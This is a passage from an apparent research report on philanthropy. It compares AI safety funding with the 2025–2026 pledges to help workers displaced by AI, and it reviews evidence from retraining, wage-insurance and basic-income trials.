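Donors can also sell their AI shares. A foundation that has exchanged its Anthropic shares for a broad mix of investments no longer gains much when Anthropic's price rises, and a crash in AI shares does less harm to its grantees. Selling is easier once a company has listed its shares and lock-ups have ended. But a donor that sells misses out on later gains if the shares keep rising, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake is so large that selling most of it quickly would push down the price.

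In November 2026 OpenAI said it would let staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models and safety systems from inside the company. The rules for these assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a way to settle disputes. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Disclosure would address the conflicts described here only if it covered an assessor's main donors and their shareholdings as well as the assessor's own investments.

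## Who has paid to help workers through automation and AI?

For most of the 2010s, banks, retailers and technology companies gave far more for worker training than all donors gave to AI safety, though few did so because of AI. In 2025 and 2026, foundations and companies made six large pledges that mention AI. The announced amounts total almost $2.6 billion, or roughly $310–610 million a year after allowing for overlaps and the number of years covered.

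### Workforce giving before 2025

In December 2013 JPMorgan Chase promised $250 million over five years for New Skills at Work, which trained people for jobs that employers were struggling to fill. In 2015 Walmart and its foundation promised $100 million over five years to help entry-level workers move into better jobs. The two pledges averaged $70 million a year in total, more than ten times the $6.56 million that the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated the whole AI safety field spent in 2016.

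Funders began citing technology as a reason for such gifts a little later. In July 2017 Google.org set aside $50 million for nonprofits that help people prepare for changes in the nature of work. That October, Google promised nonprofits $1 billion over five years, but that money also covered education and inclusion, and may have included some of the July grants. Microsoft gave $25.8 million in 2017 to Skillful, a Markle Foundation project that encouraged employers to hire for skills instead of degrees. In 2019 JPMorgan Chase added $350 million over five years, which it presented as an investment in the future of work.

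JPMorgan's second pledge, for its training programme, also came to $70 million a year. That is nearly as much as the roughly $80 million given in 2023 by the three main AI safety funds listed by McAleese, which provided most of the field's philanthropic funding.

The older foundations' money is harder to isolate. Ford's programme on the future of workers supported worker organisations and policy research more than training, and its other labour grants were part of broader work on inequality. Rockefeller's Digital Jobs Africa, launched in 2013, prepared young people for computer-based work such as outsourced office services, and AI may now threaten some of those jobs.

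Donors also paid for basic-income trials, which give people regular cash whether or not they work. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, began planning one in 2016 because he expected technology to eliminate many traditional jobs. For three years, the nonprofit that ran it, now called OpenResearch, gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The payments alone cost about $40 million.

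Other trials had less to do with automation. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, set out to raise $30 million for a 12-year trial in Kenya. In Stockton, California, a donor-funded scheme paid 125 residents $500 a month for two years from 2019. Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, gave $18 million in 2020 to a group of American mayors who wanted to run similar trials.

General workforce philanthropy was clearly larger than AI safety giving, but neither JPMorgan's first programme nor Walmart's was mainly a response to technological change. A count limited to funding that was would include Google.org's $50 million, the OpenResearch trial and some part of JPMorgan's second programme. By the early 2020s, that total might have been more or less than AI safety giving.

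Very little of this funding prepared workers for AI in particular. Google.org's $75 million AI Opportunity Fund, announced in 2024 to teach AI skills to a million Americans, was an early exception. But the fund paid for training in how to use AI, which may be of little help to someone who loses their job to it.

In July 2025 Mike Kubzansky of the Omidyar Network and Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation argued in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that other funders were leaving a gap in support for workers. In their article, *In the Face-Off Against AI, Funders Need to Have Workers' Backs* (2025), they named only four grantmakers that had begun to bring AI into their economic and social justice funding: Omidyar, Irvine, Ford and Freedom Together. They gave no total for this work, but their examples were small. The four had jointly paid for a meeting in California where nearly 300 people from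 unions, community groups and technology companies discussed how to protect workers. Omidyar and Ford had also supported the Model Alliance, which helped win a New York law giving fashion models control over digital copies of themselves.

Kubzansky and Howard didn't think retraining was enough. They wanted donors to help workers influence how employers use AI, through organising, lobbying and a role in designing the tools. About one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and Kubzansky and Howard wrote that most of the threatened jobs are in sectors without unions. Most of the large pledges that followed put more weight on training and job-matching than on increasing workers' bargaining power in these ways.

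### Humanity AI and Rockefeller's $100 million

Humanity AI, announced in October 2025, was the first of the large pledges. Its ten foundations promised $500 million over five years and chose five themes: democracy, education, culture, security, and labour and the economy. According to the MacArthur Foundation, each member agreed to make grants in at least one of these, so a member could spend nothing on workers. MacArthur also planned a separate programme, AI Opportunity, focused on the economy and the workforce.

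Part of the money goes through a pooled fund, Humanity AI. Its pledge covers five themes, and its first grants show that any one theme may receive little. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $8 million for named organisations, with the other $10 million reserved for an open call. Ten groups got $500,000 each, and $3 million went to a project led by the research institute Data & Society to hold discussions in public libraries about AI.

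Two of the ten grants have a stated purpose close to labour. The AI Now Institute will study AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and TechEquity tries to hold technology companies responsible for their effects on prosperity. If both are counted in full, they make up $1 million of the $8 million, or an eighth. Neither grant pays for retraining or replaces lost income. The members' own grants and the open call may favour workers more.

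The Rockefeller Foundation made a more direct promise of $100 million over three years for a "Big Bet on Good Jobs for America". According to Axios' *Rockefeller Foundation's $100M jobs bet targets AI disruption*, the foundation would work in places where many people have lost jobs or where AI threatens jobs. It planned to start in 20 or 30 communities, expand what worked, and eventually reach 250. It might, for example, pay the upfront cost of training for health care jobs, help parents get childcare, or persuade employers and officials to relax credential requirements.

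The foundation's wider aim is 1.6 million additional good jobs. Its $100 million comes to about $63 per job, so governments, employers and other donors would have to supply nearly all the money.

### The two AI developers

The OpenAI Foundation's initial $250 million has three purposes, and only one of them is to help workers in the near future. Siddarth and Zaremba listed wage insurance, support during job searches, easier access to unemployment benefits and help moving to growing industries. They were cautious about ordinary retraining because the evidence for it is mixed.

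The second purpose is measurement. The foundation wants better public statistics on jobs, wages and how companies use AI, including in poorer countries. It also wants to know who gains when AI creates value, since the benefits might go to consumers as cheaper services or to shareholders as profits without raising pay.

The third concerns a future in which wages make up a much smaller share of people's income. Here the foundation may support trials of public wealth funds, taxes that fall more on capital and less on labour, and ways to give citizens a lasting claim on economic growth. It might also pay for economic simulations in which many AI agents represent people and companies.

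Siddarth and Zaremba did not say how the $250 million would be split among the three, or over what period. They expected to announce the first initiatives later in 2026. Some of the money may go to projects that do little for displaced workers, such as AI tools that give legal or health advice in places where professionals are scarce.

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic pledged $200 million for research trials and evaluations of promising public policies (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*). Workers would gain mainly if governments or other donors later acted on the results, though trial participants might get help sooner. The announcement had few details about how Anthropic would spend the money.

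On the same day, Anthropic published proposals for what the US government should do if unemployment reached 5%, 10% or an unprecedented level. For the last case, it listed basic income and public investment funds as ways to share AI's gains. It also announced $150 million for a fellowship that will place early-career people in projects to spread AI's benefits across American communities. The estimates below leave out the fellowship because it is more like the Gates Foundation's work on access to AI than help for displaced workers.

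### The two coalitions

RAISE US, the nonprofit that Raimondo and Holcomb lead, started two weeks later with more than $500 million pledged. It chose Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah as its first partner states. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Bank of America among its anchor partners. Carmakers, drug companies and chip designers also joined.

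The group wants schools to work more closely with employers, so that people who lose jobs can train for ones that exist. It is also considering changes to corporate taxes and other incentives to encourage companies to keep people in work. Its founders hope that Congress will copy whatever succeeds in the states. Its advisers include the labour economist David Autor and Liz Shuler, who leads the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions.

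In October, Apple, AT&T, the Bezos family, Google and Walmart joined, which brought the total above $735 million. According to Allen, a new Policy Lab will test ways to support and retrain workers and turn the results into advice for governments and companies. RAISE US has published far more about its donors and plans than about grants to particular training providers.

More than 20 foundations launched All In for Jobs on 26 October. It is the largest of the six pledges, and the only one of the three coalitions that is both funded entirely by foundations and focused entirely on jobs. Its members had committed over $800 million towards a target of $1 billion over five years, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *All In for Jobs Aims To Mobilize $1 Billion* (2026). They plan to work with up to 250 communities and connect 500,000 Americans to good jobs, which is about $2,000 a person if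 they raise the full $1 billion.

Its theory is that practical obstacles keep many vacancies open. A parent may be unable to afford childcare, the buses may not run to the workplace, or the local college may teach skills that no nearby employer wants. Local leaders will look for these obstacles and the foundations will help pay to remove them. This approach may suit a former factory town better than a city where AI has reduced office jobs, because removing obstacles helps only if there are vacancies.

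When the coalition launched, it had not chosen its communities, and its members were not due to start meeting regularly until January 2027. The coalition calls the $800 million a commitment, but under this report's definitions it is a pledge, because most of it has no named recipient. The communities will also include some that began losing jobs decades ago, long before modern AI.

Several smaller promises fall outside these six, including Autodesk's training programme, Google.org's money for skilled trades, Walmart's grant in Phoenix and OpenAI's gift to the King's Trust.

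### Anthropic's public benefit fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic proposed a fund that could be far larger than all of these. If its shareholders agreed, it would put 5% of its shares into the new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board could then add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above a starting level that Anthropic didn't disclose.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives the labour market as one example of what the company's planned share fund might address. Anthropic wrote that "bolder approaches may be needed" than its $200 million for research, and that the fund could make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. It did not reserve any part of the fund for workers. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive its money, according to EconoTimes'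 *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

Shareholders seem to have approved the plan, though the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reported that the listing documents included the fund among the holders of non-voting shares, with 6.5% of all stock. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) put its holding at about 847 million shares. Neither described a vote. On 22 November, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) still said that the company "plans to dedicate" the shares.

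The two figures for the fund's size also do not match. At $83 a share, a $1.5 trillion valuation implies about 18 billion shares. On that basis, 847 million shares would be just under 5% of the company, while a 6.5% stake would be nearly 1.2 billion shares. The board may already have added its first extra 2%, since the listing valued the company at over 50% more than the $965 billion reported in May (Anthropic, 2026). Vonk may equally have used a different base.

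The fund's 847 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. They closed the first day at $97.17 each, or $82 billion in all, and fell 13% the next day. That fall cut the fund's paper value by almost $11 billion, about four times the headline total of the six pledges for workers.

The fund does not yet add to the count. It is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic has not given the shares away, and Faisal reported that nobody had yet received any money from the fund. Anthropic chose a company over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, and it ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. The drawback is that an ordinary company, unlike a charity, has no duty to spend its assets on charitable purposes.

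If the fund gave workers 1% of its value at the listing price each year, that would be $700 million, more than the high estimate for the six pledges combined.

The founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their own shares. Pollard valued the promise at $112 billion at the listing price. Canelakes (2026) pointed out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can withdraw it.

### How much is it a year?

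The six headline sums total $2,585 million, but some of that money is probably counted twice. Rockefeller is a member of All In for Jobs, and its own $100 million is for the same kind of work with the same target of 250 places. Anthropic's and the OpenAI Foundation's gifts to RAISE US may also come out of their own programmes.

The coalitions' totals could already include all $550 million from these three donors, which would cut the sum to about $2 billion, but an overlap that large is very unlikely. RAISE US started with a little over $500 million from what the Rockefeller Foundation described as about two dozen companies and philanthropies, so two of them probably didn't provide $450 million of it. Siddarth and Zaremba's plans also go well beyond anything RAISE US does. If labour gets only one-fifth of Humanity AI's money, the sum falls by about another $400 million.

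The low estimate below assumes the greatest overlap and slow spending. The high estimate assumes that there is no overlap and that donors who didn't state a time frame will spend their money over three years.

| Pledge | Headline sum | Stated period | Low estimate per year | High estimate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | $500 million | Five years | $1 million | $20 million |
| Rockefeller | $100 million | Three years | Nothing extra | $33 million |
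| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | None | Nothing extra | $83 million |
| Anthropic | $200 million | None | Nothing extra | $67 million |
| RAISE US | $735 million | "Multiyear" | $147 million | $245 million |
| All In for Jobs | $800 million | Five years | $160 million | $160 million |
| Total | $2,585 million | | $308 million | $608 million |

Humanity AI's low estimate of $1 million counts the two labour-related grants from its pooled fund. Its high estimate of $20 million assumes an even split among its five themes. For RAISE US, the low estimate spreads the money over five years and the high estimate over three.

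Both columns include sums without a stated period, which the counting rules exclude. Applying the rules strictly would also remove RAISE US and leave about $160 million a year, nearly all of it from All In for Jobs. That figure is too low to be useful, because RAISE US has donors and plans to spend their money.

Even the high estimate could be too low for a single year. It would rise to about $775 million if the OpenAI Foundation committed the whole $250 million within the year covered by its $1 billion pledge.

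A larger doubt is how much of this money is new. All In for Jobs had $800 million on the day it launched, an average of up to $40 million from each foundation. Some members had probably already planned similar grants and counted them towards the total, as Humanity AI's members can do with grants from their own portfolios. Such grants still count as spending on workers, but they would be weak evidence that donors had responded to AI by giving more.

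By comparison, Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety research in 2026, though that figure includes multi-year grants.

### Why did the money come when it did?

The pledges came before any mass unemployment. In June 2026, when Anthropic announced its research fund and RAISE US began, the most recent American unemployment rate was 4.3%. Employers attributed about 55,000 American job cuts to AI in 2025, less than 5% of all cuts announced that year, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks announced layoffs. Employers' explanations are imperfect evidence, because a company may rather blame technology than admit to weak sales.

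Donors were responding more to forecasts. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs by 2030 and push unemployment as high as 20%. Kubzansky and Howard opened their appeal to other funders with that warning. By the time RAISE US launched, the Boston Consulting Group had estimated that the United States could lose as many as 25 million jobs over five years, and Goldman Sachs had estimated that AI could automate a quarter of American working hours. The Goldman figure measures hours that AI could automate rather than jobs that employers will cut, so it doesn't predict a level of unemployment.

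The public was also worried. The Pew Research Center reported in August 2026 that 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs (cited in Liu, 2026, *Anthropic commits 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*). When the Ford Foundation announced Humanity AI's grants, it cited earlier Pew surveys, including one in which 55% of adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

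Several donors also thought the federal government was moving too slowly. Raimondo told Boak that she had little hope that Congress would act boldly in the next few years and didn't think the country could wait. President Trump, asked that week whether truck drivers could lose their jobs to AI, replied, "Right now, they're not." He expected building data centres and power plants to create plenty of work. A foundation might well have judged its own money less necessary if Congress had passed a large programme for displaced workers.

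Politicians were also beginning to ask what AI companies owed the public. In June Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a fund that would give the public an ownership stake in companies such as OpenAI. On the day of Anthropic's research pledge, Trump said he would talk to AI executives about "giving back". Foundations and AI companies both had reason to act once job loss became a prominent public issue. By acting, the companies might also influence what politicians would later ask of them.

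### Did the companies buy goodwill?

Critics' best evidence is the timing. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced steps towards stock market listings shortly before they joined RAISE US and Anthropic promised its $200 million. Anthropic announced its public benefit fund eight days before it publicly filed to list and a month before its shares began trading. In *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, Rao (2026) linked the plan to the coming listing and to growing public hostility towards AI.

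The gifts also cost little for a company of Anthropic's size. Vonk put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17 billion, so the $200 million research fund equals about 26 hours of sales. A company can gain goodwill through RAISE US for even less, because its name appears beside a total of $735 million and the public doesn't know whether it gave $100 million or $1 million.

The timing of the public benefit fund also has a more innocent explanation, though it doesn't show why Anthropic wanted a fund. Lise Buyer, who advises companies on listings, told Liu that Anthropic had to announce the fund then to prepare for its listing. She also said it was "beneficial from an image perspective". New investors need to know before they buy that 5% of the company is set aside. A company that waited until after listing would be giving away part of what they had just paid for.

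Amodei's behaviour fits the goodwill explanation less well. He warned about job losses in 2025, more than a year before the listing, and a company that only wanted to look harmless would be unlikely to tell people that its products might put them out of work. In June 2026 he suggested funding a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains, either of which could cost Anthropic and its shareholders far more than $200 million. Still, by warning of mass job losses he also signals to investors how powerful the technology is, and a tax introduced only after severe unemployment is a distant cost.

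An upcoming stock market listing can't explain most of the money. The foundations behind All In for Jobs supplied more of the six pledges than anyone else, and foundations can't go public. Apple, AT&T, Walmart and most of the other large companies in RAISE US went public long ago.

Those companies have other interests. Many employ large numbers of people whose work AI may change, and would benefit from trained recruits and a reputation for treating workers well. AT&T's chief executive said that the AI economy would demand new skills, and Walmart's head of philanthropy said that the companies that succeed with AI will "bring their people with them". Amazon and Google, which both back RAISE US, also own parts of Anthropic. Training that employers fund out of self-interest can still be useful if it leads to jobs people want, and not only to vacancies the donors need to fill.

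The OpenAI Foundation said it acted because there is little time to prepare and the consequences of getting it wrong are immense. Anthropic said that AI could create great wealth and still cause instability for many workers. These reasons are plausible, even if the donors also want good publicity. Outsiders can't tell from the announcements how much each motive mattered, but the donors' later conduct will provide some evidence. For example, Anthropic could publish a schedule of payments for its research fund and keep to it even if its share price fell. It could also support economists who might find that AI is destroying jobs faster than the company has admitted.

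RAISE US will face a similar problem with its policy advice, because it is studying corporate taxes while its money comes largely from corporations, including some that would pay more under a tax on automation or AI profits. Shuler's seat among the advisers gives unions a voice, but the published plans do not specify whether the advisers can overrule a donor. If the Policy Lab recommends a tax that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic would have to pay, it will be much harder to argue that they bought goodwill.

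## What does a grant buy in each field, and how good is the evidence?

At 2025 costs, $1 million paid for about two people to work on AI safety for a year. The same sum would put 125 low-income adults through Per Scholas, an American charity that trains people for IT jobs. In a ten-year study of one group of Per Scholas applicants, those offered a place earned about $42,000 more than those turned away. Nobody can produce a comparable figure for AI safety, because the field exists to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened. The evidence on helping workers is much better, but the best results come from a handful of programmes, and a close copy of one of them failed to raise earnings.

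### What AI safety grants pay for

AI safety donors mostly pay for people's time, from a few months' salary for one person to several years' funding for an organisation. They also pay for computing power and for founders to start new groups. Most new researchers enter the field through fellowships, which typically provide a mentor and a few months' income.

In 2025 about 1,100 people worked on AI safety, counting part-time staff as fractions of a full-time job. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as policy. The total in 2022 was about 400, so the workforce grew by around 40% a year. These estimates are based on the staff of known organisations and leave out people such as a university researcher who splits the week equally between safety and making language models more capable.

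In the same year Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to the field, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $29 million for AI, and other philanthropic funders gave roughly $120 million. The average is therefore

$500 million ÷ 1,100 people ≈ $455,000 per person.

This average is far more than a typical salary because it also covers computing, offices and events. Some of the 2025 commitments will last several years, which makes the average too high as a yearly cost. But Coefficient Giving's total probably leaves out policy grants, and some of the 1,100 people seem to be employed by AI companies. Correcting for either would raise the average. Dividing only the $157 million from Coefficient Giving's technical team among the 600 technical researchers gives about $260,000 each, though other funders support some of them.

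The cost per person is probably rising. If Coefficient Giving alone commits $1 billion in 2026, the field would need about 2,200 people, twice as many as in 2025, to keep the average at $455,000.

### Why nobody can measure the result

Researchers can test a training course by offering places to some applicants at random and comparing their later earnings with those of the other applicants. They can't test whether AI safety grants prevent a catastrophe this way, because there is only one world to observe. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and a funder's grants cut it to 9%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 13,500 worlds with the grants and 13,500 without them to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In a single world, a catastrophe next year and a century without one would each be consistent with either probability.

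Some AI safety work might even increase the risk. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which could help its developer earn money and build a more dangerous model sooner.

Funders therefore look at intermediate results, such as whether a group hired good researchers or whether an AI company adopted its methods. Coefficient Giving's rankings of proposals and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's curves still depend on evaluators' opinions.

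Career outcomes are relatively easy to count. MATS, a research fellowship, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded organisations in the field. These rates are high, but people who win a competitive fellowship are already keen and able, and many might have entered the field without it.

A fellowship could test whether it produces researchers by choosing at random among applicants near its cut-off and checking five years later who was working in the field. The test would not show whether those researchers make a catastrophe less likely, which is what donors care about most.

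### Training that raised earnings

Sectoral training prepares people for vacancies in one industry, and employers in that industry help design it. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes for low-paid workers and found earnings gains of 12–34% after training. The gains came mainly from participants moving into better-paying industries and occupations. The programmes screened applicants, so the results may not apply to people who would have failed the screening.

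One of the largest trials was WorkAdvance, which covered 2,564 unemployed or low-paid adults at four American providers, according to Arnold Ventures' *Long-term follow-up of the WorkAdvance study*. The providers spent between $5,200 and $6,700 per person. Per Scholas, the most experienced, raised participants' earnings substantially. Two newcomers to sectoral training had promising but less consistent results, and the fourth, St. Nicks Alliance in Brooklyn, had no positive effect.

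Per Scholas gave trainees 15 weeks of technical training, then helped them find jobs and advance. The 700 people in its part of the trial applied between 2011 and 2013. Over ten years, those offered a place earned an average of $304,500, compared with $262,500 for the control group, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025). The programme cost about $8,000 per person in 2025 dollars, so each dollar spent produced about five dollars in extra earnings.

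The gain fell from more than $5,000 a year in years seven and eight to $2,000–2,500 in years nine and ten, when the researchers could no longer rule out chance. An earlier trial with 443 people also found that earnings were 32% higher in the second year. Both trials took place at one site in the Bronx, and researchers are now running another outside New York. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that paid for the long follow-up, is keeping Per Scholas at its second-highest rating until a trial elsewhere confirms the results.

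Project QUEST, in San Antonio, Texas, supports low-income adults through college courses that lead to jobs such as nursing. Researchers randomly assigned 410 applicants to an offer of support or a control group and followed them for 14 years. Arnold Ventures' *Project QUEST* (2024) reports that those offered support earned about $6,000 a year more than the control group in years nine to fourteen, though the difference was no longer statistically significant in the last two years. The programme lasted 23 months on average and cost $14,400 per person, or $16,244 according to the San Antonio Report.

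The extra earnings slowly repaid the cost. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Project QUEST* (2022) put the average participant's gain over eleven years at $17,416 after subtracting the costs of the programme and of extra time at college.

### The copy that failed

The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government, lists the VIDA programme as an adaptation of Project QUEST. VIDA works in another part of Texas and offers much the same combination of full-time college, compulsory counselling and help with fees. Its trial had 958 people, more than twice as many as QUEST's.

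VIDA increased the share of people with a substantial college credential after six years, from 55% in the control group to 66% among those offered support. But those offered support earned an average of $8,409 a quarter, against $8,337 for the control group, a difference too small to distinguish from zero (Administration for Children and Families, *Valley Initiative for Development and Advancement (VIDA)*, 2022). VIDA therefore didn't reproduce the pay rise found in the Project QUEST trial. It is the closest thing to a second test of the model, though not an exact repeat, because it covered many occupations and the QUEST trial covered only health care.

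VIDA's result was also the more typical one. *Impacts of 10 PACE and HPOG 1.0 Occupational Training Programs* (Juras, Gardiner and colleagues, 2022) compared VIDA with nine other programmes after six years. All ten helped people gain credentials, but only Year Up raised earnings. In many cases the control group had taken similar or identical courses at the same colleges. Many trainees also stopped at entry-level certificates that lead to low-paid work, such as those for nursing assistants.

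Year Up is a full-time, year-long programme in information technology and finance for people aged 18 to 24. Arnold Ventures' *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2026) also reports on Year Up's trial of 2,544 people, in which participants earned 30% more, or $8,251, in the seventh year. Because the trial covered eight sites, it is better evidence than the Bronx or San Antonio results that a good programme can work in more than one place.

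Researchers still disagree about how strong this evidence is. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* argues that the What Works Clearinghouse gave Project QUEST and Year Up too little credit, partly because the Clearinghouse left out recent follow-ups. The paper ranks both among the most successful American programmes for disadvantaged workers, but acknowledges that they are expensive to run and hard to expand.

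### People who have lost a long-held job

Most people in these trials were young or poor, and few had lost an established career. The Hamilton Project (2023) estimated that long-serving workers who lose their jobs typically earn 15–25% less for the rest of their working lives, a total loss of about $220,000. Those who have to switch industry or occupation lose much more.

The United States tried to help such people through Trade Adjustment Assistance, which began in 1962 and stopped accepting new workers in 2022. It offered training and extended unemployment benefits to people who had lost jobs because of imports. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants in 26 states with similar unemployed workers. Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, against six for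 the others, yet they earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year. Only 37% of participants who trained for an occupation were working in it.

The researchers estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, including the cost of the programme. But many trainees began looking for work during the 2007–2009 recession, while most of the comparison group had gone back to work earlier. The two groups may also have differed in ways the data didn't capture.

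The economist Benjamin Hyman avoided the second problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022). Some government investigators approved far more applications than others, so whether a worker got help depended partly on who handled the case. Hyman's use of this near-random variation is more convincing than matching, and he followed people for longer. Among 300,000 workers, he found that approval raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, but the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, noted that in an earlier version of the study the gains faded only in states where training was short.

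Even on Hyman's figures, the programme helped few of the people it was meant for. Competition from China may have eliminated as many as two million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

#### Wage insurance

Workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead of training. If their new job paid less than the old one, the government paid them up to half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) used data on 76,500 workers and treated the age limit as a natural experiment, comparing people who had lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. To separate out the effect of disability benefit rules, which also loosen at 50, they used workers whose applications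 had failed.

Workers who qualified were 8–17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Over four years, they earned at least $18,000 more, excluding the insurance payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630. They earned more mainly because they returned to work sooner, and the jobs they found were no better. The effect on employment had disappeared by the fourth year.

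The programme more than paid for itself, because the government collected extra tax and paid less in unemployment benefits. A charity that ran the same scheme would bear the cost while the government kept the financial gains. This is a good reason for RAISE US and the OpenAI Foundation to run trials that governments can copy, rather than insure large numbers of workers themselves.

Results from other countries are weaker. A randomised trial in Canada found modest effects, and a German study was too imprecise to be conclusive. Few people took part in either scheme, partly because of strict conditions such as Canada's requirement to find full-time work within 26 weeks.

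### What $1,000 a month did

OpenResearch's cash trial paid each recipient $36,000 over three years and each member of the control group much less. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household income averaged about $29,900 before the trial. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients worked one or two hours a week less and earned about $1,800 a year less than the control group. The share in the labour market fell by 4.1 percentage points.

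Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in recipients' job quality and no significant effect on degrees, although some supporters of basic income had hoped the money would let people hold out for better jobs or go back to college. Recipients mostly spent the extra time on leisure. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second.

The trial left recipients about $9,600 a year better off, after subtracting their lost earnings and the control group's payments. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI's chief executive has long favoured some form of basic income, so it is reassuring that the researchers published results that gave his idea only limited support.

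### Is $2,000 a person enough?

All In for Jobs aims to connect 500,000 Americans to good jobs for $1 billion, or $2,000 per person. The table compares this with the cost of the programmes described above. The sums come from different years, so the comparison is approximate.

| Programme | Cost per person | People covered by $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All In for Jobs (target) | $2,000 | 500,000 |
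| Per Scholas | $8,000 | 125,000 |
| Wage insurance, maximum payment | $10,000 | 100,000 |
| Project QUEST | $14,400 | About 69,000 |
| OpenResearch cash payments | $36,000 | About 28,000 |

All In for Jobs could therefore pay for only a quarter of a Per Scholas place or a seventh of a Project QUEST place per person. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, a 2005 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argued that the modest sums spent on public retraining could not make up much of a displaced worker's long-term loss. Likewise, $2,000 is unlikely to make up much of a $220,000 loss.

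The coalition can reasonably reply that someone with the right skills for a vacancy may need only childcare or a lift to work, and that employers and governments may also pay part of the cost. $1 billion spread evenly over 250 communities is $4 million each, which could pay for a bus route or a nursery that many workers use. But none of the trials above tested this kind of help on its own, so any estimate of its effect is a guess.

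Without a comparison group, the coalition could reach its target and still not know how many people it had helped. In the third year of the Per Scholas trial, 81% of those offered training had a job, but so did 75% of the control group. At that ratio, only about 37,000 of the 500,000 people would have a job because of All In for Jobs, which is $27,000 per extra job. Others might still gain through better pay, as most Per Scholas trainees did.

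### If AI changes many occupations at once

Retraining works when people can move from a shrinking occupation to one with better prospects, and AI may affect both. In the trial, Per Scholas prepared people for jobs such as help-desk technician, and AI can now do some of that work. A donor who copied those 2011 courses today might get a much worse result, even with equally good teachers. Project QUEST, by contrast, trained many people for nursing, which involves physical care that software can't provide.

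The most relevant evidence comes from 1.9 million courses that the US government funded between 2012 and 2024. In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues compared trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. For people from occupations highly exposed to AI, training raised earnings by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 by 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attributed the gains mainly to moves into less exposed occupations. The gains could therefore shrink if AI spreads to those occupations.

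The tr
ials' results also might not hold at a larger scale. A trial with 700 people has almost no effect on New York's labour market, but if 125,000 people trained for the same kind of work, they would compete for the same vacancies and might push down wages. Some would get jobs that other applicants would otherwise have had, a loss that the trials don't measure. Hyman and colleagues similarly warn that the effects of wage insurance could change if it covered a much larger share of displaced workers.

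Not everyone in an exposed occupation will need help. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimates that 34.7 million Americans work in the occupations most exposed to AI, and that 23.9 million of them are better placed than the typical worker to change jobs. It identifies 3.3 million as especially vulnerable. If All In for Jobs spent its whole $1 billion on that group, that would be about $300 per person.

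Donors would also struggle to decide whose job loss AI had caused. In the first six years of Trade Adjustment Assistance, officials approved none of the 26 applications, largely because the rules required strict proof that imports had caused the job losses. AI's role in a layoff may be even harder to prove. Leibenluft therefore favours better support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those hit especially hard by a new technology.

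Siddarth and Zaremba accept that wage insurance, job-search support and similar measures are "not designed for worlds in which automation accelerates". Cash payments would still work in such a world, since they don't depend on finding a new job. But the OpenResearch trial took place when wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly, and its participants could choose how much to work, so it provides little evidence of how people would live on $1,000 a month if there were no jobs to take.

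### Comparing higher pay with lower risk

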